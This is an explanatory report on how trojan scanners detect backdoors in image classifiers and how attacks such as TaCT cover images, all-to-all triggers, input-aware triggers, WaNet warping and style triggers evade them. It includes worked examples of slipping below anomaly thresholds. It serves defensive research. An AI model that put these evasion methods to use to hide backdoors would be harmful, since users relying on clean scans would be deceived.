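# How backdoored models evade trojan scanners, and what a clean scan shows

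## What trojan scanners look for

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a particular pattern that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, the network behaves as its users expect. Much of the literature says "trojan" instead of "backdoor", and the two words mean the same thing here. For example, a backdoored traffic sign classifier might classify stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow square stuck on them, in which case it outputs "speed limit". A trojan scanner is a program that examines a trained network for backdoors without access to the trigger.

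Later work keeps returning to four scanners from 2019: Neural Cleanse, ABS, Universal Litmus Patterns and MNTD. That same year, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the United States intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme on the same problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories and have little or no view of the data and training behind them. Most of the early work concerns image classifiers. Large language models, which have a vastly larger range of possible text inputs, remain an unsolved problem, according to the report.

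### The downloaded model

In the usual threat model, a user downloads a trained network from a repository or pays an outside service to train one. The attacker controlled the training and could change the data, the training procedure or the weights (the network's learned parameters). The defender, who may be the user or the repository's operator, receives the weights and perhaps a small set of clean, correctly labelled inputs. *SGBA* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2021), for instance, allows the defender clean data amounting to less than a tenth of the training set. The defender does not know the trigger or the output the attacker wants, and has no specific reason to suspect a backdoor.

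*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two levels of access. A defender with white-box access can read the network's architecture and parameters, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the probability the network gives each class. The paper also distinguishes model-level detection, which gives one result for the whole network, from methods that check single inputs for a trigger or search a training set for poisoned examples. The trojan scanners in this report work at the model level.

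Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) formally define a backdoored model in *Deep Learning Backdoors*. Let F be a clean model and T a function that adds the trigger to an input. The backdoored model G returns F(x) for an ordinary input x, and a fixed output R, chosen by the attacker, for any triggered input T(x). Real attacks only approximate this definition, and researchers judge them by two numbers, one for each part.

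BadNets, an attack by Gu and colleagues, is the simplest case. The attacker picks a target label and a trigger, stamps the trigger on a random share of the training images, changes the labels of those images to the target, and trains as usual. The network learns the real task from the untouched images and learns to associate the trigger with the target label from the stamped ones. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues reproduced the attack on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with a white 4 × 4 square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The backdoored model's clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that a model classifies correctly, was 98.54%, against 98.88% for a model without the backdoor. Its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that a model assigns to the target label, was 99.90%.

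That loss of accuracy amounts to 34 extra mistakes on MNIST's 10,000 test images, and a user who downloads only the trojaned model has no clean version to compare it with, so they can't determine from ordinary testing whether it has a backdoor. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical, because a 4 × 4 patch with 256 grey levels per pixel can take about 3 × 10³⁸ forms, even before counting its possible positions on the image. Scanners therefore have to look for traces the backdoor leaves in how the network responds.

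Most of them turn those traces into a score, where higher means more suspicious, and apply a threshold. To compare scanners without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), often shortened to AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly picked trojaned model scores higher than a randomly picked clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.6 would catch two of the three trojaned models and flag no clean ones, while a threshold of 0.3 would catch all three but wrongly flag one clean model.

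### Neural Cleanse: the smallest patch that forces a label

Wang and colleagues reason that if a backdoor trigger works on any image, a change no larger than the trigger is enough to move any input to the target label. For a label without a backdoor, the smallest change that works on every image should be much larger. Their scanner therefore treats each label in turn as a possible target and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to clean images of all the other classes. Researchers call this kind of search trigger inversion.

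A candidate trigger has two parts: a pattern Δ of pixel colours, and a mask m that holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the image there. The stamped image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. For a candidate label t, gradient descent adjusts m and Δ to minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. Here f is the network under inspection, ℓ is the classification loss, which is small when the network assigns x′ to t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which for a solid patch is just the number of pixels it covers. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between a trigger that works and a trigger that is small. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in t. The mask takes values between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1, because gradient descent has to be able to change it little by little.

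A scanner can always find some patch that makes a network output a given label. He and colleagues point out that an attacker could cover the entire input with a picture from the target class, and even a clean network would then output that class. The size of a single mask therefore means little, so the scanner compares it with the sizes of the masks for the network's other labels.

Neural Cleanse compares the mask sizes using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. The scanner finds the median mask size, then the distance of each size from it, then the median of those distances. Multiplying the result by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by this scaled deviation. Wang and colleagues mark a label as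 infected if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

In an invented example, a network has ten labels whose recovered masks have sizes 95, 102, 88, 110, 97, 105, 92, 100, 99 and 20. The median is 98. The distances from it are 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 6, 2, 1 and 78; their median is 5, and the scaled deviation is 7.4. The last label lies 78 below the median, so its index is about 10.5, and the scanner reports a backdoor aimed at that label. If the attacker had instead planted a backdoor whose smallest working patch has size 85, the median and the scaled deviation would not change, but the index would drop to 1.75. The network would pass, even though the backdoored label would still have the smallest mask. In this network, any mask of size 84 or more for that label would pass.

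The same calculation works only if most labels are clean. If five of the ten labels had masks of size 20 and the other five had masks of 99, 100, 102, 105 and 110, the median would fall to 59.5, the scaled deviation would rise to about 59, and every label would score below 1. Wang and colleagues saw this limit in their tests on MNIST, where they could detect up to three infected labels out of ten when each had its own trigger.

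The basic method gave all six trojaned networks an index above 3 and all their clean counterparts an index below 2. On MNIST, the recovered mask was in the same corner as the real square and had size 12, compared with the square's 16. Two of the six networks were trojaned with a different attack, which builds the trigger to excite chosen neurons. The patches recovered from these two looked nothing like the attacker's. One was in a different part of the image and had size 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger, and it still forced the target label. Trigger inversion finds an input change that sets off the backdoor, but not necessarily the one the attacker intends to use.

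On a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the scanner flagged 23 clean labels along with the infected one. A full scan took 5.2 hours on a single graphics card, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unpromising labels early. On 32 × 32 traffic sign images, the scanner could no longer tell the infected label from clean ones once the white square trigger grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image.

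Neural Cleanse did less well when others tested it. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) compared it with their own scanner on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With triggers covering 6% of the image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the trojaned models when given the whole training set, and 20% when given one image per label. The two papers' results may differ partly because Liu and colleagues included attacks that spread faint perturbations over the image, as well as patches. Settings may also explain some of the difference, since the Neural Cleanse developers warn on GitHub of several cases in which a wrong configuration spoiled detection.

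Another of their findings is harder to attribute to settings. For a trojaned network with "airplane" as the target, the search recovered something close to the real trigger in 60% of runs and a shape that looked like a wing in the other 40%, depending on the random starting point. For the clean label "deer", it produced something like antlers. Both are strong natural features, and the optimiser cannot distinguish a feature from a planted trigger of about the same size. TABOR, a successor that He and colleagues describe, adds penalties for candidate triggers that are too large or too scattered, or that block the key features of the original image. Even so, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, though it requires heavy computation. In each round, teams' detectors had to tell trojaned models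 from clean ones.

### ABS: one neuron that forces a label

The antlers were part of the motive for ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation). Liu and colleagues reason that training on images stamped with the trigger makes it a strong feature of the target label, and that one or a few inner neurons come to represent this feature. If so, setting such a neuron's activation to the right level by hand should make the network output the target label for any image. The name comes from the old practice of passing current through brain cells and observing what the patient does.

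ABS needs one clean image per label. It runs each image through the network and records the activation of every neuron. Then it varies one neuron's activation over a range, holds the other neurons in the same layer at their recorded values, and tracks each output. In the paper's example, a neuron's activation is 20 on a normal image, and the score for "car" rises sharply when it reaches 70. In networks built from ReLU units, these response curves consist of straight segments and could be calculated exactly, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS samples points instead, more densely where a curve bends.

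Healthy neurons raise outputs too, so ABS ranks neurons in two steps. For each neuron and label, it takes the smallest boost over all images of other labels, which discards neurons that boost the label only on certain images. It then scores each neuron by the gap between its most boosted label and the runner-up, which discards neurons that represent a feature shared by several classes.

The ten best candidates go to a second stage, where an optimiser searches for a small trigger for each one that raises that neuron's activation without changing the rest of its layer. This usually fails in a clean network, since neurons in a layer respond to overlapping parts of the image and changing one neuron's activation changes others too. If the search does find a trigger, ABS stamps it on held-out clean images, and the model's score is the percentage that flip to the target label.

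Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean models, a far larger set than earlier work had used. Most trojaned models scored 100%. The lowest, a traffic-sign detector, scored 77%, while a clean detector for the same task scored 5%. But some clean CIFAR-10 models reached 80%, again because of antlers. No single cut-off therefore works for all tasks, so Liu and colleagues compare the suspect neuron's score with the scores of 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same network. ABS was also faster than Neural Cleanse, taking 234 seconds to scan one traffic-sign model compared with 15,800.

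The ABS researchers also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public repository, without knowing whether any were trojaned. For one age model, ABS produced a patch that moved 88.1% of test images into the group aged 25 to 32. The researchers call the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", and nobody could tell whether it had been trojaned or was only faulty. TrojAI's researchers later used the name "natural trojans" for faults of this kind. These are shortcuts that a network learns from ordinary data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds, and an attacker could exploit them much like planted trojans. They count as false alarms for a scanner, but they may be a real weakness for the model's user.

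ABS can detect some backdoors triggered by a photo filter, which Neural Cleanse mostly misses. A filter changes each pixel differently in every image, so there is no fixed patch to recover. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) attributes such misses to existing inversion methods assuming that the trigger is a static pattern in the input. ABS also searches for a simple transformation of the whole image that excites the suspect neuron, and it detected both of the filters it was tested on.

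Liu and colleagues state that ABS assumes a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's output, and that the trigger works on nearly any input, whatever its class. Both assumptions held for the models they tested, but they warn that more advanced attacks may break them. The version of ABS that its developers entered in the first four rounds of the TrojAI competition, with code on GitHub, no longer relies on the neuron alone. While reconstructing a trigger, it also increases the target label's output directly, which makes it somewhat more like Neural Cleanse.

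### Meta-classifiers: learning the difference from examples

A meta-classifier learns to detect backdoored models from examples, unlike Neural Cleanse and ABS, which each start from a theory of how a backdoor works. The defender trains many small models, called shadow models, on the task in question, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

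A meta-classifier that separates trojaned from clean networks needs each network described in a common format. Weights are awkward to use because networks may differ in depth or layout. Xu and colleagues' method, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), feeds every network the same ten query inputs and uses its outputs as the description, so a ten-class network becomes a list of 100 numbers. The queries start as random inputs, and gradient descent tunes them together with the meta-classifier toward inputs on which the outputs of trojaned and clean models differ most. This tuning needs gradients only from the shadow models, which the defender trains. The defender only has to see the suspect network's outputs on the ten queries, so black-box access is enough.

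Defenders don't know which backdoor the attacker used, so they have to decide which backdoors to put in the shadow models. Xu and colleagues first tried using only clean models and flagging any model that differs from them, which worked only some of the time. Their main method, jumbo learning, draws each shadow model's backdoor at random from a broad distribution of possible attacks. Using clean data equal to 2% of the trojaned model's training data, they report an average AUROC of 97% across image, speech, text and tabular tasks. They also report good results on attacks outside the jumbo distribution.

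Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, had published much the same idea a few months before, for image classifiers. They learn M input images z₁ to z_M, the litmus patterns, jointly with a classifier h by minimising

Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ·Σₘ R(zₘ)

where fₙ is the n-th training network, cₙ records whether it is clean or trojaned, L is the error of h's verdict, and R penalises jagged patterns so that the images stay smooth. Scanning a new network takes one pass per pattern and no clean data. The expense comes earlier, with about 2,000 networks to train for each dataset, half of them trojaned. AUROC came out close to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on traffic signs, and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

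One of their controls replaced the learned patterns with random noise and trained only the classifier on the networks' outputs. This did well on MNIST, which suggests that on an easy task a heavily poisoned network responds differently from a clean one to almost any input, including inputs unrelated to the trigger. It was unreliable on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. It also did worse on MNIST when they used less poisoned data to plant the backdoors. With one poisoned image per hundred clean ones, the score with noise dropped to almost 60%, while the score with learned patterns stayed above 95%.

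Kolouri and colleagues used different triggers in their training and test networks, which rules out plain memorisation. But all the triggers were small patches of the same size, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they all sat in a corner, in networks of similar design. A high AUROC on these tests shows that the classifier can detect new triggers similar to those it was trained on. MNTD trains on a broader mixture of attacks, and its tests on unforeseen attacks are some evidence that this helps it generalise further. Both methods depend on the clean shadow models resembling the clean models people really train, and on the trojaned ones sharing some telltale response with the attacker's model. Neither method requires the trigger to work on every class. The backdoors that Kolouri and colleagues planted moved images from one source class to one target class, a case Neural Cleanse can handle only by searching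 every pair of classes.

TrojAI's teams also developed weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the network. The table lists the four scanners described above.

| Scanner | Signal | Assumption about the backdoor | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (trigger inversion) | One label that a much smaller patch can force than the others | A fixed, fairly small pattern that works on inputs of every class; most labels uninfected | Access to gradients and a set of clean labelled inputs, the more the better |
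| ABS (neuron stimulation) | One neuron that lifts a single label on every image, confirmed by a working trigger | A single neuron is enough; the trigger, a patch or a simple image transformation, works on nearly any input | Weights and activations, with at least one clean input per label |
| MNTD (meta-classifier) | A pattern in the class probabilities on ten tuned queries | Leaves traces like those of the randomly drawn backdoors in the shadow models | Class probabilities only, plus a small clean dataset and the computing power to train shadow models |
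| Universal Litmus Patterns (meta-classifier) | A pattern in the raw class scores on a few learned images | Leaves traces like those of the trojaned training networks | Raw class scores only and no clean inputs at scan time, but roughly 2,000 labelled networks per dataset beforehand |

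## Backdoors that affect only some classes

Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor only if one small patch can force inputs of every other class to the same label. A trigger that works on only one class changes the label of only a small share of the images, so the patch has to grow until it can force the other classes to that label without the backdoor.

A source-specific backdoor has a trigger that works only on inputs from chosen classes, called the source classes. Li and colleagues call this a "partial backdoor" and give the example of an MNIST network whose trigger works only on images of the digit 2. They credit Xiang and colleagues with noticing that such backdoors can evade any scanner that assumes a trigger works regardless of class.

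In the earlier invented network, the backdoored label had a mask of 20 and an anomaly index of about 10.5. Suppose the attacker instead plants a 20-pixel trigger that works only on class 4. The trigger still moves class 4 to the target, but the search must find a mask that also moves the other eight classes, which takes, say, 91 pixels. The mask sizes are now 95, 102, 88, 110, 97, 105, 92, 100, 99 and 91. The median is still 98 and the scaled deviation still 7.4, so the backdoored label's index is 0.9, and a clean label has the smallest mask, 88.

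### Training a network to ignore the trigger

Stamping the trigger on images from one class is not enough to plant a source-specific backdoor, one that affects only that class. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Demon in the Variant* on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs in 43 classes. They stamped a trigger on 200 images of one class, 0.5% of the training data, and gave them the target label. The trained network classified 99.6% of triggered images from that class as the target, but it also did so for 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. When they pasted the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target. It had learned to associate the trigger with the target regardless of the rest of the image, which is the kind of backdoor Neural Cleanse detects.

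Their attack, TaCT (targeted contamination attack), adds a second group of training images, called cover images, to prevent this. The attack images still come from the source class, carry the trigger and have the target label. The cover images come from other classes and also carry the trigger, but they keep their true labels. A network that assigns the target label whenever the trigger is present gets the cover images wrong, so training pushes it towards assigning that label only when the trigger appears together with features of the source class.

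The attacker needs few cover images. When attack images made up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%, the model assigned 97.0% of triggered images from the source class to the target class, along with 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. Raising the cover images to 1% cut this leakage to 4.7%, with a 98.0% success rate on the source class and 96.5% accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker in this experiment could only tamper with part of the training data. An attacker who trains the whole network, as is usual with a downloaded model, can do the same thing more easily.

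Tang and colleagues then ran the original Neural Cleanse code on 1,376 networks with TaCT backdoors, using 32 triggers for each of the 43 possible target labels. The anomaly index exceeded 2 for 89 of the 1,376 target labels (6.5%) and 3,096 of the 57,792 clean labels (5.4%). The scanner therefore flagged target labels only slightly more often than clean ones, and 2.8% of its alarms were correct.

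Tang and colleagues also tested ABS on TaCT and on ordinary backdoors. With a threshold that catches 95% of the backdoors, its false positive rate on traffic signs was 9.4% for ordinary backdoors and 95.3% for TaCT, which is no better than guessing. ABS did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, but its false positive rate was still 64.3% at the same detection rate. They suggest that several neurons may respond to the combination of trigger and source class, while ABS looks for a single one.

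Tang and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse detects a trigger more easily the more it leaks into other classes. Cover images therefore help the attacker evade the scanner even when nobody would notice the leakage in use. Their own detector, SCAn, had a false positive rate of 0.15% against TaCT on traffic signs, but it looks for two distinct groups of images within one class of the training set, so someone who has only the finished network cannot use it this way.

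### Several targets at once

An attacker can also break Neural Cleanse's assumption that most labels are clean by planting a separate trigger for every label, each of which works on inputs from every class. In an invented ten-label network, the masks might have sizes 18, 22, 20, 18, 21, 23, 20, 18, 21 and 19. The median is 20, the scaled deviation is 2.2, and the smallest mask has an index of 0.9, so Neural Cleanse finds no outliers even though all ten labels have a backdoor.

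Leaving a few labels clean would not reveal the attack either. If the last two labels had masks of about 100, their anomaly indices would be very high, but Neural Cleanse ignores outliers above the median.

An all-to-all backdoor uses one trigger to send each class to a different target, for example class 0 to label 1, class 1 to label 2, and so on, with the last class going to label 0. Every label then has one source class, and the planted trigger helps the scanner's search with only that class. Any resulting reduction in mask size should be roughly the same for every label, so no label stands out.

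These two attacks give different results when a scanner searches for a separate patch for each pair of source and target classes. In the all-to-all network, ten of the 90 pairs have small masks, and the other 80 show what size is normal. With a separate trigger for every label, all 90 masks are small, so a scanner could detect the backdoors only by comparing the masks with an absolute size limit, which would have to come from clean networks for similar tasks.

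### What the attacker gives up

An attacker with a narrow goal loses nothing by using a backdoor that affects only some classes. Someone who wants a car to misread stop signs doesn't need the trigger to work on other signs. Tang and colleagues describe a face recognition system that identifies a crooked administrator as the chief executive when the trigger is present, but recognises everyone else correctly. An attacker who wants to sell the trigger to anyone would need it to work on every face, and a single small patch would again move all classes to the target.

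Planting many targets harms a classifier more visibly. When Tang and colleagues gave more than half of the classes in an ImageNet classifier their own triggers, its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%. They were trying to defeat SCAn, which also compares each class with the median, and did not run Neural Cleanse on these networks. The five-point drop in accuracy could alert a user who knows how accurate such a network should be.

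### Searching every pair

The direct way to detect a source-specific backdoor is to search for a trigger separately for every ordered pair of classes. A network with N classes has N(N − 1) such pairs, which is 90 for ten classes and 999,000 for 1,000 classes. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class network from the TrojAI competition, with 506 pairs, in 15 hours. On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours to search for one universal patch per label. At the same speed, searching all 999,000 pairs would take about seven years.

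Neural Cleanse's shortcut of dropping unpromising labels after a few steps is risky because the true target often ranks poorly at first. In a sample of TrojAI networks, the true target had the smallest trigger after the first short searches in only 60% to 70% of cases. ABS also narrows its search early, to the ten neurons that look most suspicious. Shen and colleagues found a trojaned network in which the compromised neuron ranked 134th.

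Their method, K-Arm, postpones the choice. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each "arm" is one trigger search, either for a universal patch or for a single pair, which gives N + N(N − 1) = N² arms. After two rounds on every arm, K-Arm repeatedly chooses one arm to continue. It picks at random 30% of the time and otherwise takes the arm with the highest score. In simplified notation, the score is

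(s₁ − s)/t + β/s

where s₁ is the size of the first working trigger the arm found, s is the size of its current one, t is the time spent on it so far, and β is a fixed weight. The first term favours searches whose triggers are shrinking quickly, and the second favours those whose triggers are already small. An arm with a poor start can still win later, either through a random pick or because the others stop improving. K-Arm finally compares the smallest trigger with a fixed limit, 300 pixels for TrojAI networks, so it does not need the other labels to be clean.

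Two rounds on a million arms would take too long, so K-Arm first removes most of them with a quick test on clean images. Poisoned training images carry features of their original class along with the target label, and Shen and colleagues reason that this slightly raises the target's score even on clean images of the source class. K-Arm therefore keeps a source-target pair only if the target is among the top quarter of labels for at least 90% of the source class's clean images. On networks from TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, this cut the average scan from 1,773 to 138 seconds and lowered detection accuracy from 79% to 78%.

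The largest gain in accuracy came from checking each pair of classes in both directions. If two classes look alike, a small patch can make the network mistake either for the other. A planted backdoor usually works in one direction, and moving the target class back to the source takes a much larger patch. With this check, accuracy rose to 89%, at 278 seconds per network. K-Arm also correctly classified 13 out of 13 ImageNet networks, six of which had source-specific backdoors, in about 4,000 seconds each. ABS classified them all correctly too but took about 389,000 seconds, and Neural Cleanse did not finish.

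In about 10% of the trojaned TrojAI networks that Shen and colleagues sampled, the true target did not have the smallest trigger at the end of the search. The two-way check would also be less reliable if an attacker planted one backdoor from class A to class B and another from B to A, since the pair would then look like two similar classes. Shen and colleagues tested a different attack, which trains the network to lower the target's score on clean images so that the true pair fails the first test. The strongest usable setting of this attack reduced K-Arm's detection accuracy on ten CIFAR-10 networks to 40%, but it also reduced the networks' own accuracy from 80% to 65.5%.

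### Scoring all pairs from the network alone

*FreeEagle* (2023) describes a scanner that covers every pair of source and target classes with far fewer searches and needs no clean images. It cuts the network at a middle layer and treats the layers before the cut as a feature extractor and the rest as a classifier. In a trojaned network, the trigger's features must override the source class's features in the classifier. The scanner is based on the idea that this leaves a slight bias, so that even pure source-class features give the target label a higher probability than other wrong labels. The difference can be as small as 0.01 versus 0.00001.

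To measure the bias, FreeEagle runs a search for each class. It starts with random values at the cut and adjusts them until the classifier strongly predicts that class, with a penalty that keeps the values small. It then records the probabilities the classifier gives to all the other labels. Each search covers N − 1 source-target pairs, so the number of searches grows with N instead of N². FreeEagle runs each search twice and averages the results. The probabilities form a table with a row for each source and a column for each possible target. FreeEagle averages each column and measures how far the highest average lies above the others, relative to their spread.

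Similar classes make the result harder to interpret. Even in a clean CIFAR-10 network, images of dogs raise the probability of "cat", and a weak backdoor involving other classes can make the highest column stand out less than it does in a clean network. FreeEagle therefore flags a network whose score is unusually high or unusually low compared with a typical clean one.

The table below gives the share of trojaned networks that each scanner detected when the trigger was a patch. The first number in each cell is for backdoors that work on all classes, and the second is for source-specific ones. All false positive rates were 5% or lower.

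| Dataset (classes) | FreeEagle | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (43) | 99% / 89% | 100% / 21% | 56% / 43% |
| ImageNet subset (20) | 99% / 74% | 75% / 0% | 67% / 43% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 98% / 71% | 90% / 7% | 37% / 56% |
| MNIST (10) | 97% / 78% | 83% / 23% | 71% / 35% |

FreeEagle detected between 70% and 84% of source-specific backdoors whose triggers were blended into the whole image or applied as a photo filter, while Neural Cleanse detected at most 33%. A FreeEagle scan took less than 20 minutes, even on the traffic sign networks, where a Neural Cleanse scan took about ten hours.

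FreeEagle needs no images, but its threshold in these tests came from a sample of trojaned and clean networks of the same kind as those it later scanned. When the test pooled all datasets and attacks, as a defender who doesn't know the attack would have to, FreeEagle's detection rate fell to 65%, still well above 28% for Neural Cleanse and 21% for ABS. FreeEagle also does worse on tasks with few classes, where there are few columns to compare, and on networks whose training images were not randomly cropped, flipped or otherwise varied. An all-to-all backdoor would raise one entry in every column, so no column would stand out, and detection would depend on the score being unusually low.

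One attack reported in *FreeEagle* trains the feature extractor to give triggered images the same features as clean images of the target class, so the backdoor is in the extractor and the classifier is clean. When the attacker and the scanner split the model at the same layer, detection on traffic signs fell from 99% to 44%, but with a split that early the attack success rate was only about 5%. These tests used backdoors that work on all classes. Source-specific backdoors are detected less often to begin with, so they might need less disguise.

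### Separating planted triggers from natural ones

Searching pair by pair causes more false alarms, because a patch that only has to turn one class into a similar one can be very small. In a clean ImageNet network, for example, a 25 × 25 pixel patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, makes the network classify 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in TrojAI's second round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. Some of these networks had two classes of blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre.

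Their answer, symmetric feature differencing, checks a trigger that another scanner has already found. It compares what the trigger changes inside the network with what distinguishes the two classes anyway. Let a_S and a_T be the activations at one inner layer for a source image and a target image, and let h be the rest of the network. An optimiser looks for the smallest mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, such that

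h((1 − M)·a_S + M·a_T) = T and h(M·a_S + (1 − M)·a_T) = S

Copying the masked neurons from the target image to the source image has to change the label to T, and copying them the other way has to change the label to S. Both are required because a one-way search misses triggers that suppress features of the source class instead of adding features of the target.

EX-RAY computes one mask between clean source images and clean target images, and another between clean source images and the same images with the trigger. If the masks largely overlap, the trigger consists of the ordinary differences between the classes, and EX-RAY discards it as natural. Because the optimisation is noisy, EX-RAY also tests whether each mask works in place of the other, and discards the trigger if so. A network with no triggers left passes as clean.

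On the second-round networks with polygon-shaped triggers, ABS alone caught 254 of 276 trojaned networks but wrongly flagged 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced false alarms to 19 and detections to 198. Across all the TrojAI and ImageNet tests, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms from ABS and lost up to 30% of the correct detections. Added to Neural Cleanse, it cut false alarms from 332 to 73 and detections from 180 to 127. On the competition's hidden fourth-round test set, ABS with EX-RAY reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for ABS alone. The developers could tune the combination on the training networks beforehand.

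The lost detections include some planted triggers that happen to resemble a natural difference between classes. In one trojaned network, the source and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY discarded the trigger as natural and passed the network. An attacker who knows about the check could choose such a trigger on purpose. Liu and colleagues also tried to defeat the check by training a CIFAR-10 network so that triggered images produce inner activations like those of the target class. They still detected the backdoor, but at the strongest attack setting that left the network usable, they also flagged 13 of 20 clean networks. The trojaned network's accuracy at that setting was 82%, compared with 89% at the weakest.

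## Triggers that change with the input or spread across it

Neural Cleanse searches for one mask and pattern that it stamps unchanged on every image. Source-specific backdoors use this kind of fixed patch but limit the classes it works on. An attacker can also make a trigger that works on every class without a fixed patch, for example by computing a new pattern for each image or slightly warping the whole image.

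An unusual trigger is often not enough to get past a scanner. During training, a model tends to learn whichever feature of the triggered images most easily predicts the target label, and that feature may be much simpler than the trigger the attacker designed. Several attacks solve this by adding training images that almost carry the trigger but keep their true labels, which is the same idea as TaCT's cover images.

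### A new trigger for every image

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) replaces the fixed patch with a generator, a second neural network that takes an image x and returns a mask and pattern g(x) made for that image. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier but hands over only the classifier.

The classifier trains on ordinary images with their true labels and on images carrying their own trigger, labelled with the target. It also trains on "cross-trigger" images, which carry the trigger made for some other image x′ and keep their true label. The training loss is the classification error on all of these plus a weighted diversity loss,

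‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

which grows when the generator returns similar triggers for different images.

When Nguyen and Tran removed the diversity loss on CIFAR-10, the generator returned the same pattern for every image. The classifier then had to give identical inputs both the true label and the target label, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, the rate for random guessing. When they instead removed the cross-trigger images, the network trained well, but a trigger made for one image worked on almost any other. Neural Cleanse detected this version with an anomaly index of 9.43, far above its threshold of 2.

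With both additions, the attack success rate exceeded 99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and Neural Cleanse flagged none of the three networks. When Nguyen and Tran put a trigger made for one image on another, the network still gave the correct label for 88.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 96.8% of traffic signs. The attack therefore breaks Neural Cleanse's assumption that one pattern works on all images. ABS relies on the same assumption, since it confirms a candidate trigger by stamping it on held-out images.

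Harikumar, Do and colleagues (2021) point out in *Semantic Host-free Trojan Attack* that a trigger that changes with each input is impractical in the physical world, because every new viewing angle or change of light would need a new pattern. The attacker can't just put a sticker on a stop sign, and must be able to alter the image file before the network receives it.

### Bending the image

A few months later, *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) proposed a trigger that warps the image instead of adding anything to it. The attacker picks small random shifts on a coarse grid and smooths them into a field that gives, for each point of the new image, where in the original to take the colour from. The attacker uses the same field every time, but the change in the pixels depends on the image. A patch of plain sky hardly changes while a sharp edge moves, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce the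 trigger.

Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in the first version. For the CIFAR-10 target "airplane", it recovered a few scattered dots, much smaller than the airplane-like shape it recovered from a clean network. The backdoored network had learned pixel-level artefacts left by the warping, which a few dots could imitate.

To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran added a "noise mode", in which some training images go through a randomly disturbed version of the field and keep their true labels, so the network has to learn the particular warp. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate was 99.55%, clean accuracy was 94.15%, and accuracy on images with disturbed warps was 93.55%. Neural Cleanse did not flag the networks on any of the four datasets, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 their anomaly indices were even lower than those of clean networks. It did not flag the all-to-all version either, although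 that version's attack success rate fell to 78.6% on a face dataset.

Meta-classifiers don't assume that the trigger is a patch, but their results depend on which backdoors they were trained on. Wang and colleagues tested two of them on WaNet in 2022. Universal Litmus Patterns detected one of 20 trojaned networks and flagged none of the 20 clean ones, while MNTD detected 16 trojaned networks and flagged four clean ones. MNTD was trained on a broader mix of backdoors, which may explain some of this gap, but the two tests also used different network designs.

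### Changing the style of the image

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a sunset style as the trigger. The attack, DFST, first trains a CycleGAN on the classifier's training images and a set of sunset photographs. A CycleGAN learns to translate between two sets of images without needing matched pairs. The resulting generator gives any image a sunset look by changing nearly every pixel, differently in each image. The assumption that the trigger is small fails here, because a patch that imitated the style would have to cover most of the image.

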